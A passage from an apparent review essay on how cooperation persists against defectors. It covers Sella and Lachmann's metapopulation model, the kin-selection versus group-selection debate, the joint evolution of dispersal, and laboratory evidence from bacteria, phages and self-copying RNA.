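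Michael Gilpin's 1975 model does include such extinction. Its predators live in separate patches and are either prudent or selfish. Selfish predators eat all the prey in their patch and then starve, while prudent ones leave enough prey to live on. The model also allows migration between patches and chance changes in the mix of predators within each patch. According to Sella and Lachmann, Gilpin found no conditions under which the two types coexisted.

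Gilpin's model has no lasting supply of defectors, so once the selfish type dies out, nothing brings it back. Sella and Lachmann believe that mutation, or more patches and perhaps a spatial arrangement of them, would produce the coexistence they describe. This is plausible, since mutation reintroduces defectors in their own model, but they did not test it on Gilpin's.

### The argument over relatives

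Maynard Smith introduced the term "kin selection" in the same 1964 article as his haystack model, to distinguish the process from group selection. The model shows how hard the two are to separate, because the mice in a new haystack are siblings.

Sella and Lachmann sort explanations of cooperation into three categories: behaviour that eventually benefits the individual, for example through reciprocity; kin selection; and structured-population models, which include the haystack model and their own. They add that the distinctions are not always sharp. For example, they count "statistical kinship", in which similar individuals meet more often than they would by chance, as kin selection, but their own model also has this property.

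Janssen and Goldstone's denial of kin selection is most convincing if the term means favouring relatives. As they describe the model, an agent's success depends on its own fitness, and it plays the game with its whole group. A contribution to the common pool also benefits any defector in the group. Agents can leave the group they were born in, and nothing in the description requires them to recognise relatives or treat them differently.

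The opposing argument starts from a broader idea of kin selection. Prigent and Mullon explain in *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal* that Hamilton had already seen that kin selection doesn't require relatives to recognise each other if they seldom move far, because an individual's neighbours are then likely to be relatives. This is especially true of Sella and Lachmann's sites, where all the cooperators in a new population descend from one founder unless another migrant joins them, so most of the benefit of cooperation goes to copies of the same gene.

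Cooperation also disappears without single founders, as in Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's ant colonies under equal migration rates. This is the best evidence for kin selection, because it shows that the mechanism requires common descent within a site.

Alan Grafen made a similar case against Timothy Killingback and colleagues, who had modeled the evolution of altruism with limited migration and groups of varying size. They had claimed that kin selection could not fully explain their results. In *Detecting kin selection at work using inclusive fitness* (2007), Grafen showed how to calculate relatedness in the model and found that kin selection explained the outcome quite accurately. He thinks the same analysis is possible whenever individuals' effects on each other's numbers of offspring are additive.

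Grafen also distinguishes inclusive fitness, a method of analysis, from kin selection, a process that works through genetic similarity due to common ancestry. The method can apply even where there is no kin selection. In *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017), Joshi, Couzin and colleagues simulated moving individuals that inherit both a strategy and a tendency to stay close to others. Offspring start at random places, so neighbours are no more closely related than any two members of the population.

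Cooperators and defectors nevertheless evolved different tendencies to stick together, and movement sorted them into groups of unequal composition. Cooperation rose and fell but persisted. It did best at intermediate speeds, since groups could not form if individuals moved very little or very fast. The sorting made cooperators meet one another unusually often without common descent. By Grafen's definition this is not kin selection, whereas Sella and Lachmann's model does involve kin selection.

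Common descent is only part of the explanation. The first defector at a site is often the mutant offspring of a cooperator, and it exploits its own relatives, whose shared pedigree does not protect them. Hamilton's rule depends on similarity in the behaviour itself, and an invasion destroys that similarity within a few dozen steps.

Relatedness alone also does not predict which cooperators last. On the lattice, cooperation persisted with a = 1.01 and died out with a = 1.06, although single cooperators founded the populations in both cases. The higher value increases the benefit of meeting a cooperator and reduces the cost of being one, so at any fixed relatedness r, Hamilton's rule favours cooperation more strongly at a = 1.06, where it died out. To predict the outcome from relatedness, one would have to work out how r changes as larger populations produce more defectors, which means following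 the life cycle of the sites anyway.

In the three-state model, each occupied site contains only one type at any moment, so r is 1. A calculation from a snapshot would therefore always favour cooperators, even when D/μ is below 1 and they are certain to disappear. A complete kin-selection account would have to include the takeovers, which the model treats as instantaneous.

### What equivalence would settle

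Van Veelen argues that both descriptions of a model can be correct, and that each captures something the other misses. He considers it important whether cooperating reduces the actor's own fitness. If it does, cooperators can spread only if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. If the actor gains but its group-mates gain more, cooperation can spread even in randomly formed groups. Van Veelen regards group selection as a form of kin selection only in the first case.

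Sella and Lachmann's model falls almost entirely under the first case. With the usual payoffs, an individual loses by cooperating in any group of two or more. A lone individual on an empty site, however, does better as a cooperator than as a defector. An individual can also do better by cooperating in very small public goods groups. To that extent, turnover could work without help from relatives.

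Van Veelen proved that Hamilton's rule always predicts the direction of selection in linear public goods games, where each contribution has the same effect however many others contribute. When contributions reinforce or weaken each other, the rule can be wrong if it includes only costs, benefits and relatedness. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* (2013) likewise shows that, when fitness is linear, the condition for a rare social gene to spread in competing groups is identical to Hamilton's rule. It gives more general conditions for other cases.

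The statistical version used for the two sites avoids the problem by letting B and C change with the mix of types. This keeps the arithmetic exact, but B and C have to be recalculated at every step. Sella and Lachmann's example payoffs are close to linear, since meeting a cooperator instead of a defector adds 0.21 to a cooperator's payoff and 0.25 to a defector's. The gap is wider in their larger survey of conditions (b = 0.9, c = 0 and d = 1.6), where the gains at R = 10 are about 1.01 for a cooperator and 0.7 for a defector.

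Where the kin-selection and group-selection descriptions are equivalent, data on how the share of cooperators changes cannot show that one is true and the other false. The phrase "without kin selection" then describes only what a simulation's designers left out, such as the recognition of relatives, rather than a result of the simulation. Relatedness would still be part of the explanation, because anyone who describes the process as group selection has to explain why some groups have many more cooperators than others. In Sella and Lachmann's model, the reason is that a single individual founds each group.

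Another exchange shows how easily such disputes arise. In a group selection model that Nowak developed with Traulsen, cooperation is favoured under weak selection if

B/C > 1 + n/(m − 2),

where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups, as Discover's *Cooperation and multilevel selection* reports. With groups of up to 10, the benefit must be more than twice the cost if there are 12 groups, but only 10% above it if there are 102. A reply soon followed under the title "Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process". Its main point, according to Khan (2007), in *Group & kin selection*, was that the groups seldom split and spent long periods subject only to their internal dynamics. Those are conditions under which group members become close relatives.

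Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, defend inclusive fitness against recent proposals to replace it in textbooks with a simpler count of an individual's offspring and those of its relatives. They attribute the theory's supposed failures to misunderstandings, and the simpler count's successes to two errors that cancel out.

### When dispersal evolves too

Kin selection is further complicated because individuals that stay near their relatives can help them but also compete with them. If groups have a fixed size, the extra offspring that cooperation produces mostly take breeding places from other relatives. In a standard model with equal groups and non-overlapping generations, the benefit of helping relatives and the harm of competing with them cancel exactly. In Sella and Lachmann's model, this competition is weaker because local populations can grow and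 their migrants can settle empty sites.

Prigent and Mullon examined another solution, in which dispersal evolves together with cooperation. In their model, each group always contains N adults. Each adult either contributes to a common good or does not, and its offspring then disperse with a probability that depends on how many adults contributed. Some dispersers die on the way, and the rest compete for places in randomly chosen groups.

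With groups of four, a benefit of 1 per contribution and a cost of 0.3, a contributor gets back 0.25 and so loses 0.05 overall. At these values, cooperation cannot evolve if dispersal is unconditional. When dispersal could depend on cooperation in the group, cooperation often spread from rarity to the whole population. This required offspring to leave more readily when one adult cooperated than when none did, so that the additional offspring were less likely to compete with their relatives.

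The risk of dispersal had a large effect. When 5% of dispersers died, simulations with 125 groups remained in defection. When 85% died, the simulations switched between full cooperation and full defection but spent more time in cooperation. These switches differ from the invasions that end a single site's life cycle because they affected the whole population and came from chance changes in dispersal behaviour. In some other conditions, cooperators and defectors coexisted. Cooperators then dispersed less than defectors on average, but their dispersal depended more on the group's composition.

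Parvinen (2013) studied the joint evolution of cooperation and dispersal in a metapopulation of small local populations that catastrophes could wipe out. This risk gave individuals a reason to disperse besides avoiding competition with relatives. One of the four possible outcomes was complete defection with continued dispersal, which Sella and Lachmann's condition b < 1 rules out.

Sella and Lachmann also hold the migration rate D constant and equal for both types. If D could evolve, both types would benefit from leaving a collapsing site, but a cooperator would do best on an empty site, while a defector would need one that cooperators had already settled.

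## Evidence from microbes and self-copying molecules

Sella and Lachmann choose their payoffs and migration rate freely. In living microbes, fitness depends on measurable processes, such as how fast cells divide and how much of a shared nutrient they release. Waite, Cannistra and Shou built a simulation from such processes in *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation* (2015). In laboratory experiments, bacteria, viruses and self-copying RNA molecules have gone through parts of a site's life cycle, although researchers usually carried out the other parts by hand.

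### Cells that release a resource

In the simulation, cooperators release a resource that every cell at the same site needs in order to divide. Defectors use the resource but release none. Migrants move at random to any other of the 144 sites, so sites have no neighbours. Waite and colleagues chose this migration rule to make conditions unfavourable to cooperation.

A cell's birth rate per hour is

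V·S/(K + S),

where S is the amount of resource at the site, V is the highest possible birth rate, and K is the amount of resource at which births reach half that rate (10 units). V is 0.45 for cooperators and 0.5 for defectors. Each new cell uses up 5.5 units. Cooperators die at a rate of 0.1 per hour and defectors at about 0.083. A cooperator at a nearly empty site releases 2.4 units per hour, and this amount falls towards zero as the number of cells approaches a million.

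These rates produce a dilemma much like Sella and Lachmann's. Defectors outgrow cooperators at every level of the resource, but a population of only defectors runs out of the resource and dies, while a population of only cooperators can sustain itself. However, a cell's fitness depends on how much resource has built up at its site, not directly on which cells it meets.

Founding a population is also riskier in Waite and colleagues' model than in Sella and Lachmann's simulations, where a lone cooperator's line cannot die out by chance before a defector appears. In Waite and colleagues' model, a single cooperator on an empty site started a lasting population in 41% of trials. A lone defector there lives for about 12 hours on average and leaves no lasting population. Cooperators mutate into defectors at 10⁻⁷ per hour, but defectors never mutate back, because a mutation is far more likely to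 destroy the ability to make the resource than to restore it. Every new cooperator population therefore descends from earlier cooperators, whereas it is unclear who founds the new groups in Ichinose and colleagues' chases.

### Rescue by chance

Waite and colleagues first filled every site with 100,000 cells, half of them defectors. Since all the sites had the same mixture, their populations collapsed together. In most runs, cooperators died out before defectors at every site, and no cells were left after about 200 hours.

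Occasionally, however, the last defector at a site died before the last cooperator. The remaining cooperators then multiplied quickly, and their migrants settled sites that defectors had emptied. In one run, defectors outlasted cooperators at 143 sites, and cooperators spread from the only site where they outlasted defectors. McAvoy and colleagues observed a similar effect of chance in populations that began with ten individuals, whereas in this model the collapse itself reduces a population of 100,000 to a few cells. Chance then partly determines which type dies out first.

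Cooperators survived in 15 of 133 runs at a migration rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and in none of 131 runs without migration. If every site has the same independent chance of a rescue that leads to lasting cooperation, this survival rate corresponds to about one such rescue per 1,200 sites. On the same assumption, cooperators would survive in about 70% of runs with ten times as many sites. The low survival rate therefore depends partly on the number of sites, and also on a starting state in which everything collapses at once.

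Cooperators also survive by chance at some sites when there is no migration, but only for a while. Mutation eventually produces new defectors there, and the cooperators cannot move to another site.

### How much migration is enough

The rates above imply that a site with only cooperators levels off at about 770,000 cells, where births equal deaths. At a migration rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, about one cell leaves such a site every 13 hours. At 10⁻⁹, one leaves every 1,300 hours, and Waite and colleagues found that rates below this had much the same result as no migration. At 10⁻⁵, almost eight cells leave every hour. Above that rate, the sites behaved much like a single well-mixed population, in which cooperators lose. Sella and Lachmann's survey could not reveal this upper limit on migration.

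In the 15 successful runs at D = 10⁻⁷, cooperation lasted for at least 10,000 hours, although the mean-field condition seems to rule this out. The condition requires D/μ to be greater than 1, but the mutation rate μ is also 10⁻⁷, so D/μ is exactly 1. Most founders also fail, which makes the condition harder to meet.

The likely explanation is that defectors take over slowly. In Sella and Lachmann's three-state model, a cooperator site becomes a defector site as soon as the first mutant appears. At a full site in Waite and colleagues' model, the resource is so scarce that a new defector has a birth rate of only about 0.111 per hour, against a death rate of 0.083. Its line dies out by chance three times out of four. If it survives, it grows by less than 3% per hour and needs several hundred hours to become common. In 400 hours, about 30 more cooperators leave the site, each with a 41% chance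 of founding a population if it lands on an empty site. The mean-field condition is therefore too strict for organisms whose defectors spread slowly at crowded sites.

### How much to release

Waite and colleagues also varied how much resource each cooperator releases. The second and third columns below follow from the model's rates, and the fourth uses a curve that they fitted to their simulations of single founders:

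| Highest release per hour | Growth of cooperators alone | Cooperators at a full site | Founders that succeed | Survival of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 units | 34% per hour | 770,000 | 41% | Occasional |
| 1.2 units | 12% per hour | 540,000 | 24% | Much more frequent |
| 0.6 units | 1% per hour | 83,000 | 7% | Improved, but less than at 1.2 |
| 0.3 units | Negative | None | None | None |

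A cooperator needs 0.55 units per hour to replace itself, because it dies at a rate of 0.1 per hour and a new cell uses 5.5 units. If it releases 2.4 units per hour, more than three quarters of its output is available for growth, including the growth of defectors. At 1.2 units, the surplus is much smaller, but a founder still has a reasonable chance of succeeding. At 0.6 units, almost no surplus remains for defectors, but nine out of ten founders fail.

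At 0.6 units, cooperation also needed more frequent migration. Waite and colleagues suggest this was because several cooperators had to arrive at the same site to start a population. Another reason may be that a full site contains only about a ninth as many cells as in the standard case, so far fewer migrants leave it at the same migration rate per cell.

This resembles Sella and Lachmann's finding that cooperation can last longer when cooperators gain less from one another. That effect should disappear once crowding limits growth, but it persists in Waite and colleagues' model because the amount released also determines how many cells a full site can support.

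### Putting collapses out of step

When every site started full, cooperators survived more often if there were no defectors at first. Mutation then produced defectors at somewhat different times at different sites, so some sites emptied while others still had cooperators to send out.

The result was the opposite when half of the sites were empty, with cooperation surviving more often if half the cells at the occupied sites were defectors. In runs that started with only cooperators, the occupied sites filled up and sent migrants to the empty ones, which soon filled up too. Defectors appeared at all the sites within a fairly short period, slowly increased, and made the populations collapse at nearly the same time.

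With defectors present from the start, the occupied sites collapsed early. Meanwhile, empty sites received their first arrival at different times, a cooperator at some and a defector at others. The collapses that followed were spread out over time, so there were usually cooperators somewhere when a site became empty. As with Maynard Smith's patches of predators and prey, these differences in timing kept the whole system from dying out.

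Defectors help in this case because the simulation begins with many sites in the same state. In a long-running system, sites are already at different stages, so adding defectors would probably not help. In the surviving runs, the share of cooperators swung widely at first and then settled into smaller, lasting oscillations.

Waite and colleagues found another way that small numbers can help cooperation. They added cells adapted to scarcity, which grow more slowly than ordinary cells when the resource is plentiful, but die half as fast and need only a tenth as much resource to reach half their highest birth rate. Cooperation survived more often when each site started with one adapted cooperator and one adapted defector. The adapted cells took over once ordinary defectors had used up the resource, and with 144 sites, the adapted defector was almost certain to die out first in at least one.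 Starting with ten or a hundred adapted cells of each type did not help in this way, because chance rarely removes a whole group of defectors before the cooperators.

### Bacteria regrouped by hand

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) tested whether cooperators' overall share of the population can rise while their share falls in every group. They engineered two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Cooperators make a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on an antibiotic resistance gene. Defectors respond to the molecule without using resources to make it.

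Chuang and colleagues prepared cultures with different shares of cooperators and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Defectors grew faster than cooperators in every mixture, but cultures that started with more cooperators grew larger. The researchers then combined equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures and found that the overall share of cooperators had risen by about 10 percentage points on average across 19 trials.

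The researchers created the differences between groups themselves in that test, but let chance create them in another. They diluted an equal mixture so heavily that each of 288 wells received only a few cells. They then grew the cells, first without antibiotic and then with it, and combined all the wells. The cooperators' overall share rose if the average number of founding cells per well was low enough. With many founding cells, the wells were too similar for this to happen.

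Chuang and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using the combined population from each round to found the next. With an average of two to three founders per well, the share of cooperators rose from 10% to over 95% within five rounds.

A calculation for the first of these rounds helps explain why the number of founders must be so small. With an average of 2.5 founders per well and 10% cooperators, about 78% of the defectors land in wells with no cooperator and grow poorly in the antibiotic. A cooperator can always use at least its own output and that of its descendants. With 25 founders per well, only about 8% of defectors would be without a cooperator.

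The payoffs form a many-player prisoner's dilemma, because a cell does better by not making the molecule, whatever the mix in its well, while a well of cooperators outgrows a well of defectors. Defectors spread within wells and the wells grew unequally without intervention, but Chuang and colleagues ended every local population at once, mixed the survivors and founded the next populations themselves. The experiment is closer to Maynard Smith's haystacks than to dynamic persistence, because defectors do not have to empty a well before cooperators can start again.

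The length of each round also matters. If cultures grow until they stop on their own, those with 20% and 80% cooperators reach similar sizes, and cooperators no longer gain overall. The experiment therefore shows that small founding groups can reverse the direction of selection, but only if a person or a natural process breaks up the groups early enough.

### When the collapse creates small groups

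Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) adapted this system in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* so that defectors could make the populations small. In their version, the shared molecule lets *E. coli* tolerate gentamicin, an antibiotic that kills cells, so a group with too few cooperators shrinks instead of just growing slowly.

Their experiment had two rounds. In the first, they distributed a dense mixture among many wells, so all wells had nearly the same composition. They let the cells grow and build up the molecule for 15.5 hours, and then added the antibiotic. Populations with fewer cooperators collapsed further, as did populations with 20% cooperators at a higher dose.

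Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues then followed two cases that began with 20% cooperators, one at 9.5 and one at 13 micrograms of gentamicin per millilitre. The higher dose left so few cells that, when they were spread among new wells, many of the occupied wells contained only cooperators or only defectors. Wells of cooperators recovered more strongly from another dose of antibiotic. When all the wells were combined, the population usually grew again and the share of cooperators rose.

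This goes further than Chuang and colleagues' experiment because a lack of cooperators made the collapse severe enough to produce the small founding groups. The researchers still distributed the cells, added the antibiotic and combined the wells. They also set the initial share of defectors, which hardly changed during the first round, so the experiment did not include a gradual invasion. Most of the evidence for recovery comes from separate measurements of wells with only one type, supported by a few complete sets of wells the researchers followed to the end.

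Two side effects could have made survival depend less on cooperators. Some defectors became resistant through mutation and no longer needed the shared molecule. Cells from a crowded culture also took longer to resume growth, which protected them from the antibiotic whether or not the molecule was present. In both cases, defectors could survive without cooperators, so their site would not become empty. Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues argue that these effects matter less after a severe collapse, because few cells remain to mutate or crowd one another.

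The experiment tested a prediction of their computer model, in which collapse and recovery repeat endlessly. However, that model's mechanism is closer to the ecological public goods game than to turnover among lasting local populations. Individuals form random groups at every step and disband after each game. Low density again removes the dilemma by making the groups small.

### Cheats that drive populations extinct

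The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperates naturally. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) describes how tens of thousands of starving cells gather to form a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some strains produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with cooperators.

Fiegna and Velicer put such strains through cycles of famine and feast in experiments published in 2003. According to Waite and colleagues, some of the defector strains drove the mixed population extinct. Other laboratory studies have found that defectors can spread quickly and cause large population crashes.

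Here invasion and extinction follow from the bacteria's own behaviour, although the researchers imposed the periods of starvation. The experiments did not test founding or recolonisation, because there were no empty sites for cooperators to settle. The order of payoffs fits Sella and Lachmann's condition where the defectors cannot sustain a population alone. Defectors gain in mixtures, and cooperators do better together than defectors do together.

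These defectors also suggest a simpler explanation for how a type that cannot live alone, like the defectors in Sella and Lachmann's model, could have arisen. If a defector is a cooperator that has lost an ability its species had come to depend on, it never had to live alone. The condition b < 1 then requires no earlier period of milder conditions, although this explanation does not show how the cooperators themselves first evolved.

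Cooperation can also recover without migrants. Waite and colleagues mention a collapsing *Myxococcus* population that survived because a defector mutated into an unusually effective cooperator. An experiment on dynamic persistence would need to track descent to distinguish this kind of recovery from recolonisation.

### Viruses that use up their hosts

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can also be cooperators or defectors. *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* (2012) reports an especially direct test of the payoffs. Researchers engineered a T7 phage to produce an enzyme that helps it multiply on bacteria with a protective capsule. The enzyme floats freely, so ordinary T7 phages can use it without making it. The engineered phage multiplied more than the ordinary phage when the two grew separately, but less when they grew together.

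This is the conflict at the centre of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers separated the types by hand and started the cultures at similar densities. The experiment therefore measured the game but did not test whether cooperators could escape defectors by founding new populations.

Other phages cooperate by killing their hosts more slowly. A phage that kills quickly can outcompete a slower one, but it also uses up the bacteria both need. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011) describe restrained consumption as a form of altruism, because it leaves resources to less restrained competitors but may help the group last longer.

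Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, studied this conflict in T4 phages and *E. coli* spread across many linked populations. Allowing migration only between certain populations favoured "prudent" phages with low infectivity and virulence, while unrestricted migration favoured "rapacious" phages that entered and left their hosts quickly. The rapacious phages were better competitors but less productive, because they soon eliminated the local bacteria.

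Eshelman and colleagues traced the difference to mutations in a single gene, *rI*. These mutations increased virulence and were more common under unrestricted migration. They were enough to explain why the phages that competed best produced the fewest offspring, so the conflict between individual and group success does not require complicated genetic changes.

Rapacious phages displace prudent ones where they share hosts, but prudent phages produce more when they are alone, so the payoffs are ordered much as in a prisoner's dilemma. However, prudent phages also kill bacteria and need new ones to survive. A population of them cannot last indefinitely on its own, whereas cooperators at a site without defectors can in Sella and Lachmann's model. The phages competed and lost their hosts during the experiment, but the researchers controlled which populations exchanged migrants.

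The result agrees with Waite and colleagues' finding that too much mixing removes the advantage of cooperators. It also shows that the pattern of migration matters as well as the rate. When migrants can go anywhere, a rapacious phage that has used up its hosts can reach distant populations with plenty of bacteria. It is more likely to run out of places to go if migrants can only reach certain populations.

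However, restricted movement does not always favour restraint. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) point out that spatial structure is expected to favour parasites that transmit less, and that killing a host too quickly can reduce a parasite's transmission. They studied phages that killed their host, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, at different speeds when several infected the same cell. Fast killers did better within a shared host but transmitted less to new hosts.

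Leggett and colleagues set up 24 metapopulations of 12 wells each and followed them for three transfers, or about 20 phage generations. Each well began with 100 bacteria and 100 million phages, so that many phages would infect the same cell. The phages came from lines with different killing speeds, so selection acted mostly on variation already present. Their work weakens any general claim that separate populations favour prudence, because the effect of separation depends on how killing speed and transmission are related.

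*Stochastic microbial dispersal drives local extinction and global diversity* (2024) models phages and bacteria in connected habitats. In an isolated habitat, the stronger of two phages always took over. Across connected habitats, its strength also made local populations less stable, and the two phages could coexist. The weaker phage can persist without an advantage in any habitat, just as cooperators in Sella and Lachmann's model can persist without an advantage at a mixed site.

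In most of these experiments, a person or a machine moved the organisms, but bacteria can also move between linked habitats on their own. *Gradient metapopulation microfluidic ecologies shape genetic and biofilm drivers* (2026) describes an experiment with swimming *E. coli* and T4 phages in a network of tiny connected chambers, where phages were more concentrated in some places than in others. Bacteria that the phages could not infect appeared within 20 hours. The experiment was about resistance and included no cooperators or defectors, but a similar device might allow bacteria to found, invade and resettle populations without being transferred by hand or machine.

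### RNA molecules and their parasites

The simplest experimental counterpart of cooperators and defectors consists of RNA molecules rather than living cells. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (2022), a "host" RNA carries the instructions for part of an enzyme that copies RNA. The surrounding mixture contains *E. coli*'s protein-making machinery, so the host RNA gives rise to the enzyme that copies it. Accidental recombination creates shorter "parasitic" RNAs that have lost these instructions but keep the ends that the enzyme recognises, so it copies them too.

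Parasites arise from hosts by mutation and cannot multiply without them. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020) describes parasites as inevitable even in the simplest copying systems. The hosts can survive if separate compartments stop the parasites from spreading everywhere.

In the 2022 experiment, these compartments were microscopic water droplets in oil. In each round, the RNAs copied themselves for five hours at 37 °C. The researchers then diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh droplets containing the protein-making machinery but no RNA, and shook the mixture vigorously. The shaking made droplets merge and split at random, which carried RNA into the fresh ones.

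An RNA type must multiply fivefold in each round to offset the dilution, so a type that does exactly this has an absolute fitness of 1. Parasites that never shared a droplet with a host would fall to a fifth of their number every round, leaving only about one in ten million after ten rounds. This decline corresponds to b < 1. A host alone in a droplet can still multiply, just as a lone cooperator can on an empty site.

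The amounts of host and parasite can rise and fall in turn. *RNA World Modeling* (2022) describes an experiment with this type of system in which the populations oscillated regularly as new dominant hosts and parasites kept replacing earlier ones. Part of this cycle therefore comes from evolution, whereas the cycle in Sella and Lachmann's model repeats with the same two types.

Parasites appear, invade and cause hosts to decline in infected droplets without intervention, but the researchers supply the empty droplets and the movement between droplets. Mixing a droplet with others also ends it as a separate group, whether or not its parasites have destroyed its hosts. The supply of empty droplets stays the same even when parasites are rare, so the system lacks the feedback by which the deaths of local populations create room for new ones.

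*Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system* (2018) replaced the manual transfers with a reactor through which droplets flow continuously. Parasites again appeared spontaneously and depended on the hosts' enzyme. Automation makes long experiments much easier, but the reactor still provides the fresh droplets.

This system may also not be strictly a prisoner's dilemma. Parasites benefit from hosts and contribute nothing, and hosts do better without them, which matches most of the required order of payoffs. But hosts and parasites differ in length as well as in whether they provide the enzyme, so any difference in how fast the enzyme copies them combines the disadvantage of helping with the effects of carrying a longer sequence.

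The number of RNAs that start in each droplet has a large effect. In a theoretical study, *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* (2019), molecules that make the copying enzyme could coexist with parasites under many conditions, without anyone selecting the best droplets. But the enzyme-makers remained common only when the average number of starting molecules per droplet was close to one.

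If half of the molecules are parasites and they enter droplets at random, a host has a 61% chance of avoiding them when droplets average one founder, but less than a 1% chance when they average ten. Sella and Lachmann's single founders and Chuang and colleagues' bacteria, with two to three founders per well, were both near the favourable end of this range.
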